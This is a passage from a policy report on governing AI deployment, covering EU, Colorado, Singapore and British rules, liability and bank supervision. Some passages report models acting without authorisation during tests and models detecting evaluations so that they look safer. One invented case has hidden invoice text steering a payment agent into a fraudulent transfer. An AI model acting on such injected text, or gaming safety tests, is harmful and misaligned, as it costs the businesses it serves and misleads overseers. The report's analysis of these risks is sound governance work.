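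Better containment could prevent most harm of this kind. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. However, isolation can make a test less realistic and so easier for the model to recognise. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet during its own testing, and the model took unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Testers have to balance realism against the danger to outsiders, who have no say in the decision.

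### Use inside the developer

A law requiring tests before release might never have applied to the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, particularly for AI research, and some never to be released.

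The gap before release can be long even for a model that reaches customers. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, and Anthropic released the model 47 days later. A test during that period can protect customers, but it may come too late to prevent harm from what the model does inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from misaligned models as more likely through the company's own use than through outside use. Anthropic has a process for reviewing models before it deploys them internally.

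Outsiders can learn only a limited amount about this use. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

Earlier testing would solve part of the problem. Stix and colleagues want developers to test whether a system secretly pursues its own goals before using it internally, restrict which staff can use it, and share safety information with selected government agencies. They also examined more than 20 laws and proposals in the United States and the European Union and found that most could cover internal deployment under some interpretations of "deploy".

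A developer that uses its own model to write code or run research is also a deployer. The questions a supervisor might ask a bank, such as who can stop an agent and how quickly, apply equally to OpenAI's evaluations in July. The developer's staff had the authority to stop the evaluation in June but didn't, so a better capability test might not have helped.

### Open-weight models in business

A company can also adopt a model that no American tester examined before its release. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a programming tool.

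The developers of these models may run their own evaluations. Outsiders can also test a model once they can download it, but by then it has already been released. A company that customises the model may change how it behaves, so published results for the original version may no longer apply.

Neo Research, an AI research lab, found that Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also tell when they were being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. According to a summary by Bharadwaj, Goodfire and AISI found that newer open-weight models more often say that they suspect a test, and that this makes them look safer than they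 are. Buyers should therefore be careful about choosing an open-weight model because of a good safety score.

Better tests would make those scores more useful, but they would not give the US government authority over a developer in China. The House chairs recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would restrict deployers. A narrower rule could require a company to use its own tasks to test the exact version it runs. Open weights make this easier in one respect, because the model on the company's machines doesn't change until the company changes it.

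## How law and contracts divide duties between developers and deployers

A company that alters an AI system it bought or downloaded may take on some of the developer's legal duties. Legislators find it hard to say when this should happen, because knowledge of the model and knowledge of the setting are split between developers and deployers. Wang warns of "authority without consequence" if developers control what happens inside companies whose losses they don't share. Deployers face the opposite risk of having to answer for a model they had no way to examine.

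### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, treats general-purpose models such as Claude separately from the AI systems that companies build with them. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to document them and share information with the companies that use them to build AI systems. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, secure it and report serious incidents.

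Most deployer duties in the EU AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan. The Act calls the company that puts such a system on the market its provider, which is often a software supplier rather than the model's developer. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and must explain how to use it.

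Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the deployer's duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives the current wording. A deployer must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must monitor the system, keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that even correct use puts people at risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

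Article 26 comes close to requiring what Rosenbacke and colleagues want, a named person with power to stop a system. But it doesn't ask the deployer to show that its overseer has ever stopped anything, or could do so in time. The duty to keep logs covers only those the deployer controls, so if a supplier stores all the logs, the deployer could comply without having any.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe where and how often they will use it, whom it may affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must then send the results to the authorities.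 A bank would need an assessment for an AI system that scores loan applicants but not for its payment agent.

A deployer may sometimes rely on an assessment the supplier has already done. This saves a small organisation a good deal of work, but it undermines the reason for asking deployers to do one, which is that they know the local setting.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, a retailer that uses a general chatbot to write advertisements and then instructs it to rank job applicants takes on the duties of a company that sells recruitment software, even if it changes nothing else about the system.

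The original supplier must then hand over technical documentation, explain known failures and give the retailer enough access to test the system, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to a supplier that never agreed to the new use, but it also gives every supplier a reason to exclude such changes in its terms. The retailer would then have a developer's duties and little of the information needed to fulfil them.

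None of these three articles applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. This amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU says technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than it had expected.

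The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applied to every deployer. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must take measures to support that knowledge. Among the transparency duties, the EU deferred only the marking of AI-generated content, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. The others, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT.

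| Duty under the AI Act | Who carries it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Document general-purpose models and inform companies that build on them | Model developer | Applies |
| Support staff knowledge of AI | Suppliers and deployers | Applies in a weaker form |
| Tell people about AI use (Article 50) | Suppliers and deployers | Applies, after a deferral for marking content |
| Oversee, monitor and log high-risk systems (Article 26) | Deployer | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
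| Assess effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Some deployers | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Take over the provider's duties after a change (Article 25) | Deployer that makes the change | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

The Omnibus also added a ban, in effect since 2 December, on AI systems that create sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. A developer breaks the ban by selling a system meant for this purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. This division is sensible because only the developer can build the safeguards and only the deployer chooses what to ask for. Responsibility is much harder to divide for a hiring tool, where a biased result may come from the model, the employer's data or both.

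### Singapore's guidance and Colorado's law

Singapore's guidance on AI agents addresses deployers directly. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced it in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Under the guidance, organisations should keep people accountable for what agents do, settle duties with outside parties such as model developers, and decide in advance where a person must approve an action, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), a May update added advice on agents bought from other companies and on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

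The framework is voluntary, but the legal publisher Conventus Law notes that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, including agents they buy. Wang interprets Singapore's approach as placing authority firmly with deployers, and the EU's as leaning towards developers.

For the bank's payment agent, Singapore's guidance is more relevant than Article 26. The guidance covers agents whatever their purpose, whereas the EU's list of high-risk uses leaves out most ordinary payments. Nobody can penalise a firm merely for ignoring the guidance, but a court might still treat it as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

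Colorado replaced the broad duties in its 2024 AI Act with narrower ones before the Act was enforced. The Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care and carry out yearly impact assessments. The replacement drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

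Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that materially influences decisions about a person's work, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. Developers must tell deployers what the technology is for, where it should not be used, how to review its output, and when an update is likely to change its performance. Deployers must tell people that the technology is being used. They have 30 days after an unfavourable decision to explain the technology's role in it, and they must offer human review on request "to the extent commercially reasonable".

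Colorado defines that review more strictly than Article 26 defines oversight. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output. In the earlier bank example, one employee with 29 seconds per payment would have trouble meeting that standard.

The law has wide exceptions, though. Most of it doesn't apply to health care organisations covered by federal privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. It also exempts activities relating to anti-money-laundering and fraud prevention technology, so it probably wouldn't cover the agent that FIS is building on Claude. EPIC, an American privacy group, criticises the law for these exemptions and for not letting individuals sue under it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation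 first. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. Legislators set aside $46,190 for enforcement and other work under the law for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt some of the detailed rules by then. Draft rules appeared on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses would see the final rules only shortly before they had to comply. The attorney general had said enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that a policy statement doesn't bind anyone.

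Davis Wright Tremaine thought a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI might delay the law, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was already suspended. However, on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave the deadline as 1 January, so a deployer would be unwise to count on a delay. He also notes that the law covers nonprofits and does not exempt small organisations.

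### What counts as an incident

Incident reporting helps other organisations avoid harm that one has already encountered. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the supplier, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU has postponed this duty, along with others. Colorado's new law has no comparable duty.

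Important events can fall outside a definition of this kind. If a second employee stops the bank's agent from sending $40,000 to a fraudster, nobody has lost anything and the bank has nothing to report, although the same trick may work on another bank. If an update makes agents at 500 firms overpay a bill by $3,000 each, the losses total $1.5 million, but each firm could reasonably decide that its own loss isn't serious harm to property. The EU duty wouldn't cover these agents at all unless their use was on the high-risk list. A duty that covered only products on the market would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's internal evaluations.

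The deployer also has to recognise the incident. If a triage tool rates a patient as low risk and she dies at home, the hospital may never connect her death with the tool. If this happened once at each of 40 hospitals, the deaths could seem unrelated. The supplier would be much more likely to notice the pattern if every hospital sent it a short note whenever staff doubted a rating.

If deployers had to report everything, a small authority could not read all the reports. A more practical rule would require full reports of serious harm and only a few lines about near misses, with copies to the supplier. The deployer would still decide what counts as a near miss, so a supervisor would need to check its records occasionally.

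Few governments seem ready to control how AI is deployed or to handle incident reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the World Internet Conference, rated 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness. About a fifth of the countries (roughly five) had relatively stable arrangements for deployment control, which the report groups with reducing risks and limiting permissions. About a quarter (roughly six) had such arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

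The same countries did much better at setting standards and monitoring signs of risk, where about two thirds had stable arrangements. About a third had stable arrangements for managing agents' permissions and tracing who is responsible for what agents do. Governments have apparently found it easier to write standards than to set up ways of acting on them.

Qiao and colleagues rated countries using public information up to 31 August 2026, so a country that keeps its arrangements private would score badly. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, and the researchers say their sample supports no conclusions about other countries. The indicator for deployment control doesn't measure how well a government supervises its banks or hospitals. An arrangement that looks stable on paper may work badly in practice, so the ratings may be too favourable.

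### A small firm's loss

Contracts, courts and insurers also divide responsibility, including for uses that AI laws don't cover. The following case is invented, but it uses familiar types of contract and insurance terms.

A wholesaler with 12 employees pays its bills through an AI agent, which it rents from a software supplier for $500 a month. A fraudster emails an invoice that appears to come from a regular trading partner but gives a new account number. Hidden text in the invoice tells the agent that someone has already confirmed the change. The agent pays $60,000, and the bank recovers only $10,000. The wholesaler still owes its real trading partner the money, so it has lost $50,000. Neither Article 26 nor Colorado's law would help, because the agent made no decision about a person's job, credit or anything similar.

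The wholesaler turns first to its contract with the supplier, which makes customers responsible for checking payments and limits the supplier's liability to the past year's fees of $6,000. If the agent worked as the supplier promised, the supplier owes nothing. If the supplier had promised to screen files for hidden instructions and failed to do so, it owes at most $6,000, which might not cover the wholesaler's legal fees. The wholesaler has no contract with the developer of the underlying model.

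To win a claim for negligence, the wholesaler must show that the supplier owed it a duty of care, that the supplier failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss. The wholesaler's case would be much stronger if the supplier had ignored a warning from the model's developer about hidden instructions. The supplier would reply that a careful business phones its trading partner before paying into a new account. If a court put 40% of the blame on the supplier, it would owe $20,000, but the limit in the contract might also apply to negligence and reduce that to $6,000.

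The wholesaler could also sue the model's developer, and the limit in its contract with the supplier may not apply to that claim. But many common-law courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence claims. The wholesaler would also have to prove that the model, not the software around it, caused the loss, and it probably lacks the records to do that.

The firm's liability insurance doesn't help either, since that pays claims other people make against the firm. Its separate crime policy pays up to $25,000 for fraudulent transfers, but only if an employee confirms any new account details by phone. Nobody phoned, so the insurer can refuse. Some policies might also exclude losses caused by AI, even if the firm had met every other condition.

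| Outcome | Supplier pays | Insurer pays | Wholesaler bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier not at fault, insurer refuses | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Supplier at fault, limit applies, insurer refuses | $6,000 | $0 | $44,000 |
| Supplier 40% at fault, limit fails, insurer refuses | $20,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Supplier not at fault, insurer pays anyway | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

The wholesaler bears at least half the loss in every row, before legal costs. That gives it a strong reason to be careful next time, but the supplier has much less reason to improve the agent. If the same flaw cost 100 customers $50,000 each, they would lose $5 million, while the supplier would owe at most $600,000 under its contracts. A $1 million fix would be well worth making for the supplier and its customers together, but not for the supplier alone unless it feared losing customers. If the supplier had to pay for everything,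 though, customers would have little reason to pick up the phone.

The position changes if the agent harms someone else, for example by sending a customer's refund to a stranger. The customer can claim against the wholesaler, which can't avoid liability by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. If the customer also sued the software supplier, the wholesaler might have to pay the supplier's liabilities as well as its own under an indemnity clause, which is a promise to cover the other party's liabilities.

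Colorado's law limits such clauses in discrimination cases. A court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did wrong, and a contract can't make one of them pay for the other's discriminatory acts. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology in a way the developer intended or agreed to. These are good rules, but they wouldn't help the wholesaler, whose loss doesn't involve discrimination.

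The law still allows companies to insure against discrimination claims. This makes sense, because an insurer charges for the risk and can require precautions, while an indemnity may only move the cost to whichever side had less bargaining power. An insurer that covers losses from AI has good reason to ask whether the wholesaler limits what its agent can pay. If insurers widely excluded those losses, they would have no reason to ask, and small deployers would lose one of their few outside checks.

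### What buyers can demand

Deployers often object that they can't fairly take responsibility for a model they can't inspect. Its parameters are usually secret, the supplier may replace it with little warning, and few customers employ anyone who could make sense of it. This is a real difficulty, though people buy many things they can't inspect. The owner of an office building can't judge the steel in a lift cable, but she can ask for the inspector's certificate and make sure the lift has an emergency stop.

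A buyer of an AI agent can similarly ask for evidence, logs and a right to stop. The wholesaler could run the agent on 300 of its old invoices before letting it pay anything. If the agent made no mistakes, the wholesaler could use the earlier rule for perfect test runs to estimate an error rate of no more than about 1%, assuming future invoices resemble the old ones. Fraudulent invoices don't resemble them, so the wholesaler would also need the supplier or an independent tester to show how the agent handles files with hidden instructions.

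Logs would record which version of the model handled an invoice, what it read and which checks it made. They would give the wholesaler a better chance of proving whether the model, the supplier's software or its own staff had failed. The wholesaler should get the right to see these logs in writing before an accident, because afterwards the supplier may prefer to keep them to itself. Advance notice of updates is valuable for similar reasons. Colorado will require developers to give notice of important updates to the technology its law covers, but within "a reasonable time", which may be after the change.

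The right to stop may be the most useful of these terms because the buyer can use it without understanding the model. The contract should let the wholesaler switch off the agent at once, without a penalty, and take its payment records elsewhere. But to use this right in practice, the wholesaler needs someone who can pay the bills by hand, which will be difficult if it has dismissed its only bookkeeper.

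The main weakness of this approach is unequal bargaining power. A large bank can negotiate, and its supervisor may require it to, but the wholesaler will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. The EU's AI Office may publish free model terms, but only for contracts between companies that supply high-risk systems and their own suppliers. Terms written for ordinary deployers would help small firms more.

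Large public buyers could help too. If a national health service refused to buy any agent whose logs it couldn't export, suppliers would have a reason to build log export, and many would probably offer it to other customers. Such purchasing conditions can spread faster than legislation, but they work only where the supplier wants the contract enough to meet them.

Suppliers sometimes withhold information as a trade secret. Colorado allows this but requires the developer to tell the deployer that it has withheld something the deployer needs for its own disclosures. A buyer who knows what is missing can adjust how it uses the product. The wholesaler, for instance, could have had its bank hold any payment above $5,000 to a new account until an employee approved it, which would have stopped the $60,000 transfer without any help from the supplier.

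## Banks: the most developed supervision of AI in use

A bank's supervisor can ask to see how the bank checks its AI, while a wholesaler can decide for itself how closely to check the agent it rents. American supervisors were examining banks' models long before frontier models existed. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Over the following decades this work grew into model risk management, in which banks validate, monitor and limit the models they rely on.

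### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk, which bankers usually call SR 11-7 after its number at the Federal Reserve. They defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as forecasts of loan losses. The Federal Reserve told banks to consider the harm from decisions based on models that are "incorrect or misused". Even a correct model can be misused. For example, a model that accurately predicts defaults on car loans may mislead a bank that applies it to mortgages.

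Validation under SR 11-7 has three parts. For a model that estimates each borrower's chance of default, validators first examine the design, including whether the data and assumptions suit the purpose. Second, while the bank is using the model, they check that the right data are going in and compare its estimates with those of other models. Third, they compare its predictions with what happened. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers an average default risk of 2%, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely move that total by more than 28, so 260 defaults would suggest that the model was too optimistic or that the economy had changed.

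The guiding principle of SR 11-7, which ContrarianAI's *Federal Reserve SR 11-7* summarises for banks, is "effective challenge", or criticism from objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. This depends on validators' incentives, competence and influence. It is weakened if their bonuses depend on launching the model, if they don't understand the model, or if traders can ignore them. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly call for a named person who can stop an AI system.

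Internal auditors also check the validation, without repeating it. They look at whether the validators did it properly, whether the validators were independent, and whether anyone acted on their findings.

A bank had to do all this for models it bought as well as for those it built, because the bank makes the loan or the trade and bears any loss. Since a supplier might keep its code secret, SR 11-7 let the bank rely more on testing the model's results with its own data in that case. The bank still had to ask the supplier for evidence, understand the model's limits and plan for the supplier withdrawing the model. The wholesaler would have liked roughly these terms, but a bank is better placed to get them, partly because it can tell the supplier that an examiner will ask.

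### How the checks failed at JPMorgan

Nine months after regulators issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, adopted a new model for a portfolio of credit derivatives that its traders ran from London. The model estimated value at risk, here the daily loss that the portfolio should exceed on only about one day in 20. The bank had been over its limit on this measure for several days. The new model roughly halved the estimate for the office that ran the portfolio, which put the bank back under the limit. The portfolio went on to lose at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

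JPMorgan published its own investigation in January 2013. It found that the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand, and that one of the formulas was wrong. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates:

(new − old) ÷ [(new + old) ÷ 2]

The spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the result. It would record a rise from 100 to 110 as 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The portfolio therefore looked less volatile than it was.

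JPMorgan's model review group had approved the model. But the traders' office had pressed for a quick decision, and the reviewers didn't insist on thorough testing against past results. In SR 11-7's terms, the bank had validated the model with little effective challenge. The OCC, the bank's supervisor, did not make up for this, and a Senate subcommittee later criticised it for overlooking warning signs, including gaps in the bank's reports. American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million in 2013, well after the trading losses.

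The faulty formula was only part of the cause. The traders had also built an enormous position, and the bank had tolerated breaches of other limits. One failure also can't show how many bad models the guidance kept out of use. But it is good evidence that a well-staffed bank under close supervision can follow the required steps and still approve a model because the result is convenient. A payments team that wants its new agent live by the end of the quarter would put its reviewers under similar pressure.

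### Why the 2026 guidance leaves out agents

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), still discusses development, validation, monitoring, governance and outside suppliers' products. But it covers fewer models, because a "model" must now be a complex quantitative method. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with unusual exposure to models.

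The new version of SR 11-7 is weaker than the original. Banks generally treated the original as binding, though it was never a law. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the new version.

Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope. The only reason the agencies give is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and they said they planned to ask for public comment on how banks use them. The same bulletin withdrew a 2021 statement on models that support anti-money-laundering work. Neither document would therefore cover the agent that FIS is building on Claude if a bank adopted it.

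Bankers disagreed about what the omission meant. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agents on their own, while ordinary insurance policies have large gaps in their cover for AI. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argued that the agencies left these models out because no fixed framework could keep up with them, not necessarily because they needed no governance. It also described a shift in concern from banks that use bad models to banks that use none. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell described the new guidance as more flexible and based on principles.

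There are practical reasons to treat these models separately. A validator can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but an agent that writes up a suspicious transfer often produces no number to check against outcomes. Its supplier may also replace the underlying model before a full validation is finished. Effective challenge is just as useful despite these difficulties, because an independent reviewer can still ask what the agent may do, try to mislead it and demand changes. The agencies could have kept that principle for every kind of AI without specifying the methods.

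Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in September that bank examiners could use existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely (Harker, 2026, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). By then, state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, had acted without waiting for the federal government. Their umbrella group had published a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

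### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC returned to the subject on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining how banks use AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments and customer service. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence, following a recent executive order, so the framework covers simple chatbots as well as the most capable agents. It mainly addresses generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers other models.

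Sixteen components describe how AI may affect controls that banks already have. The OCC groups them into six "pillars" and places human involvement and cybersecurity under two each.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if it goes wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human involvement, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
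| Oversight | Who watches it and who is accountable | Governance, human involvement, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, outside suppliers, internal audit and independent challenge |

The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify a use by its consequences, how much authority it gives the system and how closely people oversee it. How advanced the technology is matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that follows fixed rules and can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The April guidance would not have applied to that agent, because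 it excludes both rule-based software and agents.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), before using a system, a bank may write down what it is and isn't for, who can call on it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank can then link this record to an owner and a plan for carrying on without the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues' register of agents would hold much of the same information.

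The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The second arrangement lets the agent work faster, but some payments will go out before anyone reacts to a fault. Suppose the bank's payment agent sends 1,000 payments of $40,000 over an eight-hour day, or about two a minute. If its overseer needs 15 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, about 31 payments worth $1.25 million will have left the bank. A bank can't know how quickly its overseer can act just by naming her on a form, so it is important to measure her response time.

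Monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm, as well as average performance. An agent that handles 99.9% of invoices correctly could still be dangerous if a fraudster wrote the remaining 0.1%. The framework also covers agents that belong to customers or other outsiders and deal with the bank through its normal channels, so a bank that uses no AI agents itself may still have to decide what to do when an outside agent tries to open an account.

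### Three uses in one bank

Morrison Foerster lists factors that a bank might use to classify a system, including the consequences of its decisions, whether they can be reversed, how autonomous it is and what it has permission to do. The table applies some of these factors to three typical uses. The suggested controls are examples, not OCC requirements.

| | Drafting assistant | Credit-scoring model | Payments agent |
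|---|---|---|---|
| Likely harm | Wasted time, or a bad decision if someone trusts a wrong memo | Unfair refusals and bad loans | Money sent to the wrong account |
| Can the bank undo it? | Usually, before anyone relies on the draft | Sometimes, if it finds out | Often not, once the recipient moves the money |
| Authority handed over | Little | Some, or a lot if no person reviews the score | A lot |
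| Access | Selected documents | Applicants' financial records | Invoices and the payment system |
| Sensible controls | Staff training and spot checks | Validation, checks for discrimination, human review | Payment caps, approved recipients, an off switch that staff have tested |

On these assumptions, the payments agent needs the strictest controls and the drafting assistant the lightest. But the order can change even if the technology stays the same. If the agent may pay only suppliers that staff have already approved, and no more than $500 at a time, a single mistake costs little. A credit model that decides 200,000 applications a year without human review and wrongly refuses 1% of them would turn away 2,000 people. Most would never know the refusal was wrong, so the bank would get few complaints to alert it to the problem. The drafting assistant also needs stricter controls if a credit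 committee relies on its memos.

A bank's existing duties still apply when it uses AI. American lenders, for example, must give a refused applicant specific reasons, however complicated the credit model. The April guidance applies if that model is an ordinary statistical one, but the November framework is more relevant if the bank builds a scoring tool on a frontier model. Examiners could therefore use different documents to review the systems that score two applicants with the same finances.

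Banks classify the risk of their own AI systems, which is a weakness because a department that rates its agent as low risk can use it sooner and with fewer reviewers. An examiner can question the rating but sees only a sample of the bank's systems. Independent challenge matters most at this stage because every later control depends on the rating.

### Guidance without requirements

The framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and they should tailor their work to the size of the bank and the importance of the use. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly.

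Banks will probably pay attention anyway. The OCC still expects every bank to operate safely and within the law, so an examiner can object to a payments agent that nobody can switch off, even without a rule about AI. Lawyers were giving advice based on the framework within two weeks of its publication. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reported that Alexander Boyd, a lawyer at Polsinelli, had urged banks to record what their AI tools are allowed to do, which customer data they can access and who can shut them down. He considered this most important for agents that can change account records or carry out transactions.

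This informality lets the OCC revise a guide for examiners much faster than Congress can amend a law, and it spares a small bank with one drafting tool the paperwork meant for a bank like JPMorgan. But a bank can't be sure what will satisfy its examiner, and two examiners may ask for different things. A bank that disagrees may also find it hard to appeal, because the standard isn't official.

### Britain makes a manager answer

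British supervisors put more weight on individuals. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager personally for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

TSB, a British bank, is an example of how this can work when a bank buys its technology. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system supplied by a sister company. The system failed, many customers could not use their accounts properly, and the bank did not fully return to normal until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised the supplier properly.

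No AI was involved, but the legal position would be similar if an agent had caused the failure. The manager could not have passed responsibility to the supplier. But the personal fine came five years after the event and such cases are rare, so the risk of a penalty may not have much influence on a manager under pressure to launch. That risk could also make a cautious manager refuse useful tools, which is the problem with blame that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe.

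Britain also kept AI within its guidance on models. In May 2024, principles from the Bank of England's supervisory arm took effect for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Under them, each bank should make a senior manager responsible for model risk. Unlike the American guidance, the principles do not exclude generative models and agents.

Since 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British firms treat their customers, has also let selected firms test AI systems in real conditions, with its support, before using them widely. The FCA learns how a tool behaves with actual customers, and this live testing avoids the difficulty of making a laboratory test look real. But firms volunteer for the scheme, so the FCA will probably see the more careful ones. It may also find it awkward to penalise a firm later over a system that its own staff helped to test.

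The American framework has supervisors examine how a bank uses AI, while the British regime has them examine the manager responsible. Applying both to a bank could be useful, because an accountable executive can't do much without a list of the bank's AI agents, and the list is less useful if nobody is penalized when it is wrong.

### What banks do in practice

There is much more evidence about what supervisors ask for than about what banks do. Examination reports are confidential in the United States, so outsiders can't see how often examiners find that an AI agent has no owner or that its off switch doesn't work.

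The closest public figures cover information technology as a whole rather than AI specifically, and they are over two years old. In August 2024, about 3.8% of the institutions that the OCC supervises had adverse ratings for their technology (OCC, 2024). The share was 33% among large banks, 7% among midsize and trust banks, and 3% among community banks. Large banks have more complicated systems and get closer scrutiny, so the figures don't show that they are more careless. But a third of them had adverse ratings despite having money, specialist staff and years of supervision. Large banks are also likely to run the most agents.

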